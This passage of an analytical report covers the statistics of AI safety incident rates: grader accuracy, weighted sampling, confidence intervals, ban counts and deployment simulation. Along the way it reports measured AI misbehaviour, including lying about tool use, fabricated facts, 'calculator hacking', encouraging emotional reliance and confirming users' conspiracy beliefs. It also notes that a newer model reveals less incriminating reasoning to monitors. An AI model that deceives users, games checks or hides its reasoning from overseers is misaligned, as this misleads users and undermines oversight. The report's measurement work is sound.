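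Williams and colleagues publish what the grader flagged, without this correction. Pinterest also leaves its main figure uncorrected, but monitors the grader's error rates separately. Its staff label a reference set by hand, and the company tests the AI grader against that set before using it. People also recheck a random part of each day's sample. Meta has relied on human reviewers, and may assign two to the same item and a third to settle disagreements.

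Dobi and colleagues report that their AI grader's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers', at less than a tenth of the cost. But accuracy is a weak test for rare events. If violations occur in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a grader that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The grader also almost matched the reviewers on F1, a more useful measure here because it falls when a grader misses violations or raises false alarms.

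Sensitivity can also fall without any change to the grader. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on the model's private reasoning, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. If a future model fabricates facts as often as GPT-5.4 but its reasoning no longer reveals this, the measured rate will drop towards zero.

Changes to the measuring system can produce differences larger than any in the tables above. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, about a seventh of the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. It also forecasts about 20 bad mental-health responses per 100,000, roughly four times the GPT-5.4 rate. The model may have become much better in one category and much worse in the other, but changes in the categories or graders seem at least as likely an explanation.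 OpenAI acknowledges that it changed its system so much after the previous card that it couldn't fairly check that card's forecasts for GPT-5.5.

### Sampling the likely cases more heavily

If a provider grades a simple random sample of replies, almost all of them will be harmless. It can find more violations for the same money by sampling suspicious replies more often, then giving them less weight when it calculates the rate.

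YouTube does this with software that gives each video a risk score. It sorts views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one, and takes a separate random sample from each. Barnett illustrates the method with an invented example in which reviewers check 4,000 views in a day. The last column, the number of violations they should expect to find, is calculated from the others.

| Risk group | Share of all views | Share that break the rules | Views sampled | Violations found |
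|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

This sample deliberately includes a large share of risky videos, so it contains three times as many violations as the roughly eight expected in a simple random sample of 4,000 views. Dividing 24.4 by 4,000 would therefore give a rate that is too high, 0.61%. To correct this, YouTube multiplies each group's violation rate by that group's share of all views and adds the results: 0.04% + 0.05% + 0.05% + 0.05% + 0.01% = 0.2%.

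The estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 6,800 views. This is a useful reduction in the number of views needed, but a smaller one than a tripling of violations might suggest. Each sampled view in the lowest-risk group represents a very large number of others, so one extra violation there raises the overall estimate by 0.038 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total, compared with 0.004 percentage points for one in the high-risk group.

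Pinterest gives every post its own chance of selection, based on how many people saw it and its risk score. Each sampled post is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone, for the same number of reviews. The risk score affects only which posts the grader sees, so if the score becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased.

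This works only if every item has some chance of selection. Skipping the lowest-risk group would miss a fifth of all violations in Barnett's example, even though reviewers find almost nothing there. A new kind of abuse that the software doesn't recognise would also end up in that group.

Williams and colleagues sampled evenly, and suggest weighted sampling for future studies of very rare failures. A catastrophic error that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a random sample of one million.

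Weighting can't correct the bias in a set of conversations that someone picked for their difficulty, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be selected. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden graphic violence 16.9% of the time, roughly 1,200 times its rate in production. It had no extremism failures on them, but in production it had the highest extremism rate of the four models.

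### Why banned accounts are not a rate

Some providers publish how often they have punished users, which is closer to YouTube's removal count than to its violative view rate. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Earlier editions of its Transparency Hub list 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition).

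| Period | Accounts banned | Change from previous period |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | −37% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | +110% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | +686% |

It is very unlikely that misuse of Claude became eight times as common per conversation within six months. Anthropic could have gained many more users or become better at catching offenders. One spammer who registers a million accounts could also add a million bans. Anthropic doesn't publish a usage figure alongside the bans, so readers can't rule out even user growth, the simplest explanation.

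The grounds for a ban also seem to have widened. The two 2025 editions refer only to violations of Anthropic's Usage Policy, while both 2026 editions add violations of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Anthropic may have banned people on these grounds all along and only later listed them. Either way, the total combines people who tried to commit fraud with people who used Claude from an unsupported country and may never have asked it for anything harmful.

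Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2024, the figure was about 4%. The increase is consistent with broader enforcement that bans more innocent people, although it could also reflect a more generous appeals process.

Dividing bans by the number of accounts would give the share of accounts that Anthropic banned, which rises when detection improves, even if misuse stays the same. A ban also doesn't show how Claude responded, because Anthropic can ban a user whether Claude refused or fulfilled the request. Each banned account counts once, regardless of how many attempts the user made.

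Anthropic's child-safety figures have a similar limitation. The company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-exploitation cases, in the first half of 2026. In 84% of them, software had matched a file to a known abuse image. Anthropic uses this matching to detect material that users upload, so these reports mostly measure what people gave to Claude rather than what Claude produced.

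Enforcement counts are much more informative alongside a violation rate estimated from a random sample. Suppose a provider handles a billion replies in one year and estimates from a random sample that 20 per 100,000 contain violations, or 200,000 in all. If its enforcement team acted on 50,000 of them, it caught a quarter. If the team acts on 100,000 the next year while the sampled rate and the number of replies stay the same, the doubling came entirely from better detection.

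## Telling a real change from chance

If a provider measured the same chatbot twice, using two random samples of replies, it would get two slightly different rates even though nothing had changed. The difference is negligible for common events, but for rare ones it can be mistaken for a major improvement or decline in safety.

### How much a count varies by chance

The simplest model treats each sampled reply as a separate draw with the same small probability of containing a violation. The number of violations then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. When violations are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same probabilities and requires only one number, the expected count. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical spread, is the square root of that count.

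If a chatbot's true rate is 5 violations per 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain 10 violations on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. About 94% of such samples would contain between 5 and 16 violations, which correspond to measured rates of 2.5 to 8 per 100,000. If the true rate were 500 per 100,000, the sample would contain about 1,000 violations, and the measured rate would rarely be off by more than 6%. The relative precision depends on the number of violations found, so even a huge sample gives an imprecise rate if it contains few violations.

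A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. If many people took samples and calculated intervals this way, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A quick approximation is (count ± 1.96 × √count) / sample size. For 10 violations in 200,000 replies, that gives 1.9 to 8.1 per 100,000. The exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution and gives 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000.

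The quick version assumes a symmetrical bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this assumption for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When events are rare, the assumption can fail in much larger samples, because only the ten violations carry much information. Error bars can also represent different ranges. Williams and colleagues use bars that extend one standard error either side of OpenAI's rates, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

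### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The quick formula is useless for a count of zero, since it gives 0 ± 0. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies contain no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* trials without an event is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

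The rule also explains an estimate of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. This matches the rule, since 3 ÷ 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock considered it impossible for the fleets of the time to drive that far before release. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are now close to the 275 million, but the company drove most of them after opening its service to the public.

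*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that answers all of them safely could still have a failure rate of 0.57% on prompts of that kind. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

A test with no failures is even weaker evidence of improvement. A model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure. Halving the rate raises that chance only to 77%, so the test barely distinguishes the two models. The same test is much more informative at higher failure rates, where even a result with one failure can be evidence of improvement. We would expect about five failures at a 1% rate, and getting exactly one is about seven times as likely at a 0.5% rate as at 1%.

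### Comparing two rates

To compare two periods, an analyst can calculate an interval for the rate ratio. The calculation uses logarithms because ratios multiply. If the two periods have *a* and *b* incidents:

standard error of log(ratio) = √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

The formula follows from the Poisson model, in which a count of *a* has a standard deviation of √*a*, or 1/√*a* as a fraction of the count. For independent counts *a* and *b*, the squares of these fractions add, so the standard error of the log of the ratio is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). To get the 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × standard error). If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no change.

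OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide two real cases. The company published the rates and sample sizes (about 200,000 and 700,000 replies) but not the number of violations, so the counts below are reconstructed from these figures.

| | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 rate per 100,000 | 17.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 rate per 100,000 | 39.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 violations (reconstructed) | 36 | 10 |
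| GPT-5.4 violations (reconstructed) | 273 | 26 |
| Rate ratio | 2.19 | 0.74 |
| Standard error of log(ratio) | 0.177 | 0.372 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 1.55 to 3.10 | 0.36 to 1.53 |

The rise in hate is far too large to be due to which replies OpenAI happened to sample, though the rate could have risen by anything from about 55% to a tripling. The measured rate for self-harm fell by 26%, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly two thirds to a rise of half. They don't show whether the rate changed, so a headline announcing "no improvement" would be as unjustified as one announcing a 26% improvement.

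The GPT-5.2 sample is the main problem because it contains only about ten violations. Even if OpenAI had graded every GPT-5.4 reply ever written, the interval would run from 0.40 to 1.38. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the reconstruction, since doubling the assumed size of the GPT-5.2 sample gives an interval of 0.41 to 1.33. Both samples would have to be about six times as large to distinguish a fall of this size from no change.

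These intervals account only for chance variation. A new grader or a different mix of users could also change either rate.

### How large a sample has to be

An analyst can do the calculation in reverse before collecting any data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 95% confidence level, with equal samples in both periods, the first sample needs about 50 violations. Detecting a fall of one fifth takes about 350. The rarer the violation, the more replies it takes to find that many:

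| Rate in the first period | Replies per period to detect a halving | Replies per period to detect a fall of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 35 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 million | 350 million |

OpenAI's samples are large enough to detect a halving in the commoner categories, such as sexual content, but not in self-harm.

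Williams and colleagues used similar arithmetic to put the limit of their search for new misbehaviour at about 3 replies per 100,000. The search needs ten examples, and a behaviour with an expected count of exactly ten would fall short in 46% of samples. The team accepted a 5% chance of missing something and divided it among up to ten possible new behaviours, which leaves 0.5% for each. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, a behaviour needs an expected count of about 20, and 20 in 700,000 replies is 0.00286%. The search can miss anything rarer, even though a behaviour at that rate would occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

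Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, reached almost the same limit with only 100,000 conversations. They needed just one occurrence of each behaviour because they were looking for known behaviours, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing each behaviour. But a single occurrence gives only a rough estimate of how common a behaviour is, with a measured rate of 0.001% and an exact interval from about 0.00003% to 0.0056%.

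Sampling suspicious replies more heavily, as YouTube and Pinterest do, reduces the work needed. Another approach is to make the model more likely to misbehave and then correct the estimate for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by steering the model towards harmful answers. Some prompts in that study produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, so ordinary testing, which tries each prompt once or a few times, would almost always have missed it.

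### Many incidents with one cause

All of these formulas assume that incidents are independent. Imagine that 100 of the 273 hateful GPT-5.4 replies came from one prompt that spread on social media, and that the other 173 were unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for groups like this. For rare events, it is very close to the square root of the sum of the squared group sizes:

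√(100² + 173 × 1²) ≈ 101

The Poisson model would give √273, or about 17. With the larger figure, the interval for the hate ratio widens from 1.55–3.10 to 0.99–4.85. Hateful replies would still have become more common in the two weeks OpenAI sampled, but the model would no longer clearly have a lasting tendency to produce more of them. Even this wider interval is rough, because one group largely determines it.

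A single prolific user is less likely to distort OpenAI's figures. The company graded one reply per conversation, and few people would appear many times in a sample of 700,000 drawn from hundreds of millions of users. In a complete log, though, one person could easily account for most of the violations in a category.

Survey statisticians summarise the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to AI testing:

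design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If each user contributes ten replies with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 1,000 replies provide as much information as about 530 independent ones. The usual remedy is to count affected users or root causes, or to calculate the standard error from group totals, which requires enough groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

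Abraham and colleagues found that the Poisson model fits data from the AI Incident Database much better when it is applied to counts of incidents instead of news reports. Under the model, the variance of monthly counts (the square of their standard deviation) should equal their mean. When the team counted news reports, the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean, because a dramatic crash generates dozens of stories. The 75 incidents involving self-driving cars had 565 reports between them. When the team counted each of these incidents once, by the date it happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and the model worked well.

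Analysts who can't identify the groups can use a model that allows for overdispersion, meaning more variation than the Poisson model predicts. In the negative binomial model, which Abraham and colleagues used, the variance equals the mean plus a term that grows with the square of the mean. A simpler fix is to multiply the Poisson standard error by the square root of the ratio of variance to mean.

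The correction could change how we read the Loss of Control Observatory's jump from 158 incidents in June 2026 to 306 in July. Under the Poisson model, the interval for the ratio of July's count to June's is 1.6 to 2.3, so chance can't plausibly explain the increase. If the variance were 13 times the mean, the interval would be 0.97 to 3.9, which includes no change. The true variance is probably much closer to the Poisson value, because the Centre's original study merged duplicate posts, but two months of data aren't enough to estimate it.

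### Testing twenty categories at once

A test at the 95% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If none of the true rates in OpenAI's 20 categories had changed and the categories were independent, testing each category would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a change counts only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. The rise in hate passes easily, at about 0.001%, but the rise in extremism doesn't. Extremism had the largest relative rise of the forbidden-content categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, but the reconstructed counts are only about 2 and 32. An exact test gives a probability of around 2%, which would be convincing if extremism were the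 only category anyone had looked at. Picking the category with the largest relative rise would therefore mean picking a change with much weaker evidence than the rise in hate.

The rule of three needs the same adjustment. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a guarantee covering many unobserved events has to allow for their number. If a sample contains no examples of any of 20 behaviours, the upper limit for each one alone is 3/*n*, but a 95% guarantee that covers all 20 at once needs a limit of about 6/*n*.

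Bonferroni can hide real changes when there are many tests. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false alarms. Abraham and colleagues did this when they tested whether 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations, had affected the number of self-driving incidents in the database. None of the effects was statistically significant. Six went in the direction the team expected, eight went the opposite way and three were neutral. The team interprets this pattern as a sign that companies respond quickly to crashes, but we would expect roughly the same pattern if the events had no detectable effect and the directions were due to chance.

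### Periods that people pick because they look unusual

A similar problem arises when someone reports a month because it set a record. If a database records 16 incidents a month on average and the underlying rate never changes, the busiest month will still contain at least 23, or 44% above average, in about half of all years. The next month will probably be lower, so any safety measure introduced straight after the record will seem to have worked.

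One defence is to choose the period before seeing the data. Williams and colleagues registered their comparison for GPT-5.4 in advance, with a window from 7 to 21 days after release. After seeing the results, they corrected an error in one of their baselines. The corrected comparison was still statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but they decline to call it confirmatory.

Organisations that publish monthly figures can use a control chart, a tool factories developed to monitor production. The analyst sets limits from an earlier baseline period, often three standard deviations either side of the expected count, and investigates only the months that fall outside them. With an expected count of 16, the limits are 16 ± 3 × √16, or 4 to 28, so a month with 23 incidents wouldn't trigger an investigation. By chance alone, about one month in 500 would exceed the upper limit. The analyst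 also has to adjust the limits when usage changes. If use doubles, the expected count becomes 32 and the limits move to about 15 and 49. Overdispersed counts need wider limits.

Control charts are good at catching sudden jumps but can miss a small, lasting rise. Abraham and colleagues drew an upper limit at two standard deviations on a chart of deepfake incidents, adjusted for media attention and the availability of the software. No month crossed it, even though the average rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. They had calculated the average and standard deviation from the whole series, including the high months, which made those months look less unusual. Limits based only on the years before 2022 would have been more sensitive. Many control charts also flag eight consecutive months above the baseline average, even if none crosses the limit.

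## Making two periods comparable

A statistical test can show that a change in a measured rate is too large to be explained by chance, but not that the AI system caused it. For example, OpenAI's measured rate of hateful replies more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have been more willing to write such content, or its users may have asked for it more often. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst has to hold everything except the model constant, or correct for whatever else changed.

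| What changes between periods | Repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Keep counting under the old definition as well as the new one | The old definition misses new kinds of misbehaviour |
| Grader | Regrade a sample of old replies with the new grader | The provider must have kept the old replies |
| Products covered | Compare only the products that both periods include | Users can move between products |
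| Detection effort | Compare only what the older search methods find | It ignores the better data |
| Users and tasks | Recompute both rates at the same usage mix | It takes a separate rate for each kind of use |

### Definitions, graders and detection effort

A provider can easily keep the same definition across two periods if its reviewers record which rule each reply broke. Suppose it bans personal dosing advice in July. It can report its full July rate and a second rate that excludes replies that broke only the new rule, then compare the second rate with June's. Anthropic's totals for banned accounts can't be adjusted this way because they combine every ground for a ban in one number.

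An AI grader can change even when its instructions stay the same, because the provider may replace the underlying model. OpenAI deals with this by regrading: when it compared GPT-5 with later models on a set of difficult prompts, it recalculated GPT-5's scores because its graders had changed, as Williams and colleagues note. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, and that its new scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. A difference from a model's launch score may therefore reflect a change in the model as well as in the grader.

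Regrading is possible only if the old conversations still exist, and privacy rules often require a provider to delete them. The alternative is to run both graders for an overlap period. In this invented example, a provider switches graders in February:

| Violations per 100,000 replies | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 40 | 44 | |
| New grader | | 66 | 60 |

The incident rate was the same in March as in January after adjusting for the change of grader. The rate rose 10% from January to February under the old grader (40 to 44) and fell 9% from February to March under the new one (66 to 60). Multiplying the two ratios gives (44 ÷ 40) × (60 ÷ 66) = 1. Comparing January's 40 directly with March's 60 gives a misleading rise of 50%, because the two figures come from different graders.

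This calculation assumes that the new grader always flags 1.5 times as many replies as the old one. If it instead adds a fixed 22 false flags per 100,000, the March figure on the old basis is 60 − 22 = 38, a small fall. You can't tell which assumption is right from one month of overlap, but you could from several months with different rates.

Detection effort matters most for databases and enforcement counts. Someone comparing countries or years in the AI Incident Database could leave out the entries from Atherton's search of Kosovo's press, or run the same kind of search for the other countries and years. Repeating the search is more work, but it keeps the incidents. Leaving entries out is possible only if the database records how each one was found, just as a frozen definition requires a record of which rule each reply broke.

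### When conversations move between products

A provider that launches a companionship app will probably see its overall incident rate rise, even if its existing products stay as safe as before. Comparing only the products that existed in both periods removes that effect, but it can mislead if people or conversations move between products.

In October 2025, OpenAI described moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Suppose a default model handles 1,000 conversations with suicidal users and fails in 10% of them, while a safer model handles 100 and fails in 4%, for a total of 104 failures. If the provider sends all 1,100 conversations to the safer model and it still fails in 4%, the total drops to 44. But the safer model's failures rise from 4 to 44. If it handles about a million conversations of all kinds in each period, its rate rises from 0.4 to 4.4 per 100,000, and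 an analyst who looked only at that model would conclude that it had become eleven times worse.

The combined rate for both models gives the correct comparison here. When a provider moves conversations from one product to another, the constant set has to include both products.

### Standardising the usage mix

People can also change what they use a single product for. In this invented example, people use a chatbot only for coding and companionship, and coding grows from half of their conversations to four fifths.

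| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, incidents per 100,000 chats | 2 | 3 |
| Companionship, incidents per 100,000 chats | 50 | 60 |
| Mix (coding/companionship) | 50/50 | 80/20 |
| Overall rate | 26 | 14.4 |

The overall rate fell by 45% even though both kinds of conversation became more dangerous, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. An average conversation in the second period was less likely to go wrong, but only because a larger share of conversations were of the safer kind.

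Standardisation recalculates the second period's rate as if the mix had not changed:

standardised rate = sum of (old share of each kind of use × its new rate)

This gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 60 = 31.5 incidents per 100,000, 21% more than 26. The change in risk multiplied the overall rate by 31.5 ÷ 26, or 1.21, and the change in mix multiplied it by 14.4 ÷ 31.5, or 0.46. Together, they multiplied it by 0.55, taking it from 26 to 14.4.

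The analyst could just as well apply the new mix to both periods. The first period's rate would then be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6, and the rise to 14.4 would be 24%. The two answers are close because the incident rate rose for both kinds of conversation. If the coding rate had instead doubled from 2 to 4 while the companionship rate fell from 50 to 45, the overall rate would fall from 26 to 24.5 under the old mix and rise from 11.6 to 12.2 under the new one. Neither mix is the correct one in that case, so a provider should publish the rate for each kind of conversation.

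Rates can differ enough between topics for a change in the mix of topics to distort a comparison of two periods. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. It found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development.

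If five in every 100 conversations moved from software to relationships and Claude did not change, the overall rate would still rise by at least 0.35 percentage points. Anthropic's figures for the three kinds of potential add up to less than 2% of all conversations, so the rate would rise by more than a sixth of its original value.

Providers have the data to make this correction. Anthropic already publishes how its users' tasks change between reports. In one report, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of sampled Claude.ai conversations, slightly more than in the previous one.

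Standardisation corrects only for shifts in usage between the groups an analyst has defined. If companionship users became younger on average, their incident rate could rise without any change in the chatbot, and a correction for topic would not remove that increase. Dividing the data into more groups helps until each group has too few incidents to give a reliable rate.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

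OpenAI's deployment simulation holds usage fixed without defining any groups. OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader with fixed instructions checks it. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can see how accurate the simulation's forecast was.

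To isolate the effect of the model, an analyst can replay the same openings with both models and compare the results. Williams and colleagues publish pairs of simulated rates that appear to do this, shown here with the real rates per 100,000 replies:

| | Real use, older → newer model | Same openings, older → newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 |
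| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 |

When both models answered the same openings, GPT-5.4 still produced about 75% more hateful replies than GPT-5.2, so most of the rise in real use probably came from the model. The rate of sexual content in real use rose by two thirds under GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 produced a third less of it than GPT-5.1 on the same openings. The most likely explanation is that people asked for it more, though OpenAI's replay system may instead have handled these requests differently from ChatGPT.

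The openings also contain the old model's earlier replies. If a new model flirts with its users from the first message, the conversation may become sexual by the tenth, but a replay of the tenth message starts from a conversation in which the old model didn't flirt. Replay therefore misses the new model's effect on what users ask next. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation and found no meaningful improvement when they tried several.

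#### How good the forecasts were

The main test was whether a simulation could predict the direction of a change. For the nine categories of forbidden content, the team compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, the set of difficult prompts taken from real use. Over three model releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these (92%) and the difficult prompts for seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction.

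These percentages slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they cover only rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. The simulation's only wrong forecast among the 13 larger changes was for sexual content under GPT-5.2, though it may still have compared the two models correctly.

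Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, winning in eight of 11 categories, and worse where the rate was more stable, winning in three of nine. Five categories show the range:

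| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, while last period's rate would have predicted it poorly. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about whether the rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

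#### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people start to use the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. For example, a web search in a replay may return different results from the original. To separate these causes, the team also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

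forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old openings ÷ replay on new openings) × (replay on new openings ÷ real rate)

The first ratio measures the shift in usage, because the model and the replay system are the same on both sides. The second measures how faithful the replay is, because the model and the usage are the same. The two ratios can cancel out. If old openings doubled the rate and a faulty replay halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

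Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI finds this encouraging because engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the result is less reassuring for comparing two periods, because a change in usage over a few months could shift a category's rate by as much as 2.5-fold while the model stayed the same. Most of the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were smaller than that.

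The method also needs access to private conversations, although outsiders can run a less accurate version on public ones.

### How much rates vary under one model

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median variation was greater within one model's deployment than between successive models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger. So a new model sometimes made a big difference, but for a typical category it mattered less than which weeks were compared.

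The team warns that OpenAI updated its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments during these periods. The product therefore changed slightly from week to week even when the model was nominally the same, so the variation can't all be attributed to users.

Chance probably explains some of the variation too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If the weekly figures come from that sample, each week has around 14,000 conversations and, on average, fewer than one self-harm violation. Counts this small would vary from week to week even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

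Comparing one week before a release with one week after it gives only weak evidence about the model. OpenAI's samples range from two weeks for GPT-5.4 to 14 weeks for GPT-5. If a viral prompt tripled a rate for one week, it would double a two-week average but raise a 14-week average by only 14%. A fairer comparison would use periods of equal length and show the weekly rates. If the weekly rate under the old model ranged from 10 to 25, readers could then see that a rate of 20 in the new model's first week is unremarkable.

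### The rise in disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues also studied how disempowerment potential changed over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the team used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which are kept longer. They graded 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 from each month except the last.

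The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or wrote messages to a partner that the user sent word for word. These cases are not AI incidents in the OECD's sense, because a conversation rarely shows whether anyone came to harm. The share of rated conversations with signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August 2025, then partly declined.

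The team applied the same instructions and models to every month, so changes in the definition or the grader can't explain the rise. Growth in the number of users can't explain it directly either, because the figure is a share of conversations. Over time, software development made up less of the sample, and high-risk topics such as mental health and relationships made up more. But the rates within the high-risk topics also rose, so the shift between topics doesn't fully explain the rise.

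The team can't correct for changes in who rates conversations and why. As Claude improved, users may have sent fewer complaints about basic failures such as broken code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Consistent with this, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the rate had stayed constant among liked conversations and among disliked ones, that shift alone could have raised the overall rate by at most 11% (83.7 ÷ 75.7). A change in which conversations people rate at all could have a larger effect, and the team can't rule that out with these data.

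Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Signs of vulnerability rose more than any other risk factor the team tracked. The team doubts that people's lives became steadily harder over the year, but it can't tell whether users became more open or different people were using or rating Claude.

The sharpest rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model alone should produce a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues therefore doubt that the release fully explains the trend, and Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that "we can't pinpoint why" it happened.

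There is good evidence that disempowerment potential became more common in the conversations people rated. The evidence is much weaker that it became more common in Claude conversations in general, and weaker still that Claude itself got worse. The random sample from December 2025 is a better starting point for measuring a trend. If Anthropic graded a random sample from another week in the same way, the comparison would not depend on who chooses to rate conversations, and Anthropic could standardise the result by topic.

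### Judging a safety fix

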